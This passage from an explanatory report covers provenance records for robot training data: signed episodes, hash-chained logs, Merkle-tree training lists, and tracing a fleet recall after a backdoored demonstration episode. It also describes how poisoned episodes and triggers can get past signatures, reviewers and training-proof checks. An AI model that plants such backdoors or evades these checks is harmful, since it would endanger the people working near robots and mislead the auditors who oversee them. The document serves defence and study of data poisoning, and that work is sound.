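Signing each episode separately doesn't reveal whether someone has left episodes out, and omissions alone can be enough to create a trigger. The recorder can make omissions detectable by numbering the episodes and signing the total at the end of each session. Operators often delete failed attempts, so the record should give a reason for every gap.

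When the files reach the data store, software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends discarding any download that fails this check. It also recommends that the recipient sign the dataset on arrival, which makes it easier to tell later whether the data changed before or after the handover.

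### Why conversion breaks a hash

A hash depends on every bit of a file. Recompressing a video changes its hash, even if the video looks the same, so the recorder's signature on the original can't be used to verify the new file.

A lineage record restores the link by describing the conversion. If a program $C$ with settings $s$ turns the original file $x$ into the file $y$, the record is

$$r = \left(H(x),\ H(C),\ s,\ H(y)\right)$$

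where $H$ is the hash. Whoever ran the conversion signs $r$. An auditor who has the original and the program can repeat the conversion and check that the result has the hash $H(y)$. An auditor without the original has only the signer's word that $y$ came from $x$.

Repeating the conversion may not give an identical file, because video software can produce slightly different output on different computers. The auditor then has to compare the video frames and allow small differences, so a faint trigger could go unnoticed. The actions and joint positions are easier to check because they are plain numbers.

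*RoboLineage* (2026) presents an open-source system of the same name that keeps records like these for robot data. For each conversion, it stores the hashes of the source recordings, the location of the output, any fields the converter dropped or renamed, and any warnings. It leaves the raw recordings unchanged and treats converted files as copies that the developer can regenerate. The NSA similarly recommends storing every permanent change, even resizing or cropping an image, as a new entry with a description.

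Relabeling is harder to repeat because a vision-language model may write a different instruction the second time, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. The record should therefore include both versions of the instruction, the details of the model, and the signature of whoever approved the change. An investigator could then see who approved the change, but would still have to watch the video to judge whether the new instruction is right.

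A log can make it hard to rewrite these records later. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

$$L_i = H\left(L_{i-1} \,\Vert\, r_i\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $L_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, and $\Vert$ means the software joins the two before hashing them. Changing an old record would change every later value of $L$. The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so someone outside the company, such as a customer, should keep a copy of a recent value.

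### From the training list to a signed model

Before training, the developer fixes the list of episodes. *RoboLineage* calls this a dataset lock. The lock contains identifiers for the selected recordings, hashes of the recordings and their reviews, the robot and task settings, and converter details. When a developer mixes several sources, the list should also give each source's weight.

A developer that doesn't want to publish the full list can use a structure called a Merkle tree to publish a single hash instead. Software hashes the episodes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. Proving that an episode is on a list of $N$ episodes takes about $\log_2 N$ hashes, or 20 for a million episodes. A contributor could use such a proof to confirm that the developer had listed their recording, without seeing anyone else's.

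After training, the developer signs the model file together with the hash of the list, the version of the training code and the identity of the model that training started from. A customer can then check that the download is the file the developer released and see which data the developer says it used.

But the signature doesn't prove that the developer used only that data. A publisher could add poisoned episodes to the training data and list only the clean ones. BadVLA's attacker, who controls the whole training process, could pass every signature check described here. Chip buyers have a similar problem when the chip's designer inserts a trojan.

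### Recalling a poisoned episode

Suppose a company with 55 robots learns that one of its training episodes was poisoned. Its robots run four policies.

| Policy | Started from | Training data | Robots | Link to the poisoned episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside base model | Includes the episode | 12 | Trained on it |
| B | Policy A | New, clean recordings | 30 | Inherited A's weights |
| C | Outside base model | Doesn't include the episode | 8 | None |
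| D | Outside base model | Recordings of robots running A | 5 | Learned from A's behavior |

If the company searches only its training lists, it will find policy A and 12 robots. It also has to follow the links from each policy to the models and data that came from it. Those links lead to B and D and bring the total to 47 robots.

The link to D is easy to miss because the poisoned episode is in neither D's training data nor that of its base model. *RoboLineage* can capture this link because it records which policy, if any, controlled the robot during collection. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacked robot may store the result of the attack as legitimate experience. D is most likely to have learned the backdoor if the trigger appeared while A's robots were recording.

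The company should also search for other episodes from the same contributor. If any are in C's training data, all 55 robots are suspect, even if nobody has found a fault in those episodes. The records therefore need a lasting identifier for each contributor, which doesn't have to be their real name.

A recall also requires finding the robots that run the affected policies. *RoboLineage* records the decision whether to release a policy but leaves installation to the laboratory's own tools, and its developers haven't tested it on a distributed fleet. The company therefore needs a separate log of which model file each robot loaded and when. Each robot could report the file's hash at startup, which would also reveal robots that missed an update.

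If the poisoned episode shows the trigger, the company can act without retraining. Staff can remove the object, block the word or avoid the starting position that serves as the trigger. They can also test each suspect policy with the trigger present, because a policy trained on one poisoned episode may not have learned the backdoor. If the payload doesn't appear in 60 independent runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the trigger works less than 5% of the time under those conditions.

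Returning to an earlier policy is the quickest complete remedy, but the company must check that policy's history first. Policy A, B's parent and the obvious replacement, was trained directly on the poisoned episode. Policy C would be safer if the contributor's other episodes aren't in its training data, though it may lack some of B's skills.

Intermediate checkpoints from the same training run are less useful. Suppose a dataset has 22,900 episodes of equal length, as many as SmolVLA's, and each update uses 256 examples chosen at random. The poisoned episode would supply an average of $256/22{,}900 \approx 0.011$ examples per update, so the model would probably train on it within the first few hundred updates, before nearly every checkpoint is saved. If the episode was used only in fine-tuning, however, the company could return to the base model and repeat just that stage.

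Some additional training may also be enough. Once the company knows the trigger, it can reasonably use the self-distillation method from *TMT* on policies it can't replace quickly, though a second trigger from the same contributor could remain.

Without lineage records, the company might know only when the episode first appeared online. It would then have to suspect every policy trained after that date, including those from outside publishers that don't disclose their data.

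### Which tools exist, and which robots use them

Few provenance tools were designed for robot demonstrations.

| Tool | What it provides | Use with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboLineage* | Links between recordings, reviews, training lists and policies | Tests on three types of robot |
| Dataset cards | A written description of a dataset, its purpose and its limits | Common on Hugging Face, including for LeRobot data |
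| Croissant | A description of a dataset's files and fields that software can read | Available for many datasets on Hugging Face |
| AI bills of materials | A list of a model's datasets, software and parent models | No known published test on demonstrations |
| C2PA | Signed information about the origin and editing of media files | No known published test on whole episodes |
| Model signing | A signature over all the files in a model | Works on a policy's files without changes |
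| Proofs of training data | Evidence that a model came from particular data | Mostly tests on image and language models |

The tests of *RoboLineage* mainly measured whether it saves work without lowering quality. In 12 sessions of 30 recordings each, it cut the operators' average active time from 130 minutes to 54. Across eight other tasks, policies trained on the recordings it selected succeeded in 92.7% of runs, compared with 93.1% for policies trained on recordings that experts selected.

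Its AI reviewers also looked at 500 recordings from 25 tasks. They agreed with the experts on how to use 96.4% of them, and accepted 2.1% of the 194 recordings the experts had rejected for training. A reviewer that checks whether the robot did its task might also reject a GoBA episode. But the recordings tested were ordinary successes and failures, and the experiments didn't include an attacker who tried to poison the data or forge the records. The system relies on hashes to detect changes. Unless someone also signs those hashes or keeps a copy of them outside the store, a person who can edit the whole store could replace a recording and recompute its hash without being detected.

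Dataset cards and Croissant files describe what a dataset contains, but the owner supplies most of the information. An AI bill of materials has the same weakness. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets. A company could use them to find every product that contains a recalled dataset, if the supplier listed it. An entry that names only "LeRobot community data" wouldn't help much, because an investigator needs the version and preferably the individual episodes.

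The C2PA standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, comes closest to signing data at the recorder. Its records, called content credentials, travel with a picture or video and can list each edit. When someone edits the file, C2PA software can sign a new record that refers to the old one, so the history survives re-encoding. A robot developer would have to extend these records to the actions, joint positions and instruction, or sign a separate list that covers all the files in the episode. The NSA recommends content credentials for tracking data, but warns that they can't establish whether the content is true.

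Proving what a model trained on is the hardest part. In one approach, the developer saves checkpoints and the order of the training examples, and a checker repeats segments of the run to see if the weights change as expected. Because results differ slightly between processors, the checker has to accept an approximate match. The checker may also skip the segments that the poison affected. If there were only three and the checker repeated a random 5% of all segments, it would have about a 14% chance of repeating at least one of them.

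Statistical tests can check for signs that a model was trained on particular data. One example for robots is the watermark in *State Backdoor*, a planted starting position. A dataset's owner could use such a watermark to show that someone trained a model on their data, but not that the model was trained on nothing else. The method also requires deliberately planting a backdoor, which is a drawback in a safety measure.

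### Official guidance in the United States

US authorities have mostly offered advice. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, announced joint guidance on May 22, 2025, and encouraged defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read it. The guidance covers AI in general, but much of it applies directly to robot data. It recommends a signed log that nobody can edit unnoticed, signatures on the original data and each revision, and a check of the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop training and audit the database.

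Some datasets list web links instead of storing the files. The NSA warns that an attacker can buy expired domains used in those links and replace the files, in some cases for as little as $60. A robot developer who records only the names of community datasets faces a related risk because a dataset's owner can change the files before the next download. Saving a hash of every file at the first download and comparing it with the later copy would reveal the change.

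The guidance also recommends that buyers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that never checked for poisoned data could truthfully sign such a certificate. The NSA says that developers of base models and those who assemble datasets should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. A robot developer could request this evidence in its contracts, along with the signed session totals, a lasting identifier for each operator, and prompt notice of any poisoned episode found later.

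The NSA's suggestion to outnumber a few poisoned examples with clean data, so that the model "forgets" them, now looks doubtful. In later language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean text gave little protection, and Clarke and colleagues found cases where clean data made a backdoor stronger.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning in March 2025. The guide gives developers and auditors common names for kinds of poisoning, including backdoors, and reviews defenses and their limits. It doesn't set a threshold that a robot policy must meet.

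### European law

Most of the European Union's binding rules relevant to poisoned robot data don't apply yet. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Article 10 requires developers to properly manage their training data and information on where it came from.

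In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to robots. It moved machinery out of the group of products to which those requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the aim was to avoid overlap between the two laws.

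| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| August 2, 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By August 2, 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery |

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), will require machines to collect evidence of changes to their software and keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log could help a company find the robots affected by a recall, if the robots' policy counts as safety software. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that a correction to the law changed the original start date of January 14.

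The later AI requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which generally means AI that is a safety component or the product itself, in machinery that needs an outside safety assessment. Under the 2026 changes, AI that a company uses only for automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A policy that sorts soft toys behind a fence might therefore fall outside the rules, but one that hands knives to people would be much harder to exclude.

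In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticize the wait. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that technical standards can't fill the gap, because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

The machinery requirements are due on the same day as the AI Act's requirements for other products, so the transfer itself needn't lengthen the wait if the Commission meets its deadline. Until then, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the machinery rules for high-risk AI. Only one such standard, on quality management, was available by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

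The transfer could leave a gap in supplier controls. For products still directly under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and its AI suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Most free and open-source components are exempt, which would probably cover many community datasets. The European Union requires the Commission to carry over certain articles to machinery, but the one on supplier agreements isn't among them. A company that builds industrial robots may therefore have to get its suppliers' records through its own contracts.

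### Privacy, small laboratories and false records

The lineage records take up far less space than the raw data. In tests of *RoboLineage*, they averaged 68 kilobytes per recording, compared with about 73 megabytes of raw data. At that rate, a million recordings would require about 70 gigabytes for the records and 76 terabytes for the raw data.

Keeping the original recordings can also conflict with privacy. A raw video may show a contributor's home or family, and blurring faces before release protects people only if the unblurred version stays private. As a compromise, an independent auditor could check the conversion and sign the result before the developer deletes the originals, though later investigators would have to trust that auditor.

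An append-only log is designed to preserve every entry, which makes deletion harder still. Yet a contributor may have a legal right to have personal data erased. The developer can keep names and videos outside the log and store only their hashes in it. Someone could still identify a name from a plain hash by hashing a list of likely names and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the name.

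Contributors could also sign their uploads with lasting pseudonyms. A developer could then trace all uploads under one pseudonym without knowing who made them, but an attacker could open a new account for every poisoned episode. The host could make that harder by privately checking identities, though it would then hold a sensitive list of names.

Automated review raises another privacy problem if it sends recordings to an outside company. The hosted models in *RoboLineage* cost $11.60 to review 30 recordings, or about $8,900 at that rate for a dataset as large as SmolVLA's. *RoboLineage* also tested an open-weight model on two local graphics cards, which keeps the recordings in the laboratory. This model made the right decision on 83.5% of recordings and wrongly accepted 6 out of 100.

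Strict provenance requirements could exclude the people who make community data valuable. According to Cadene and colleagues, more than half of the datasets shared in LeRobot's format came from two models of low-cost arm. Their owners can run free signing software on a laptop, but many couldn't afford special recorders or an outside audit. For low-risk tasks, a developer could accept software signatures from hobbyists. If LeRobot created the signatures automatically, contributors would have almost no extra work.

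Records can be false at the source even with better hardware. A key locked inside a recorder is difficult to copy, but a dishonest operator can still use the recorder, and someone could feed it prerecorded video in place of a live camera feed. The collection company could make old footage harder to reuse by choosing a random arrangement of objects just before each recording. However, an operator who is present can still arrange the objects as asked, perform a poisoned demonstration and produce a valid record of it.
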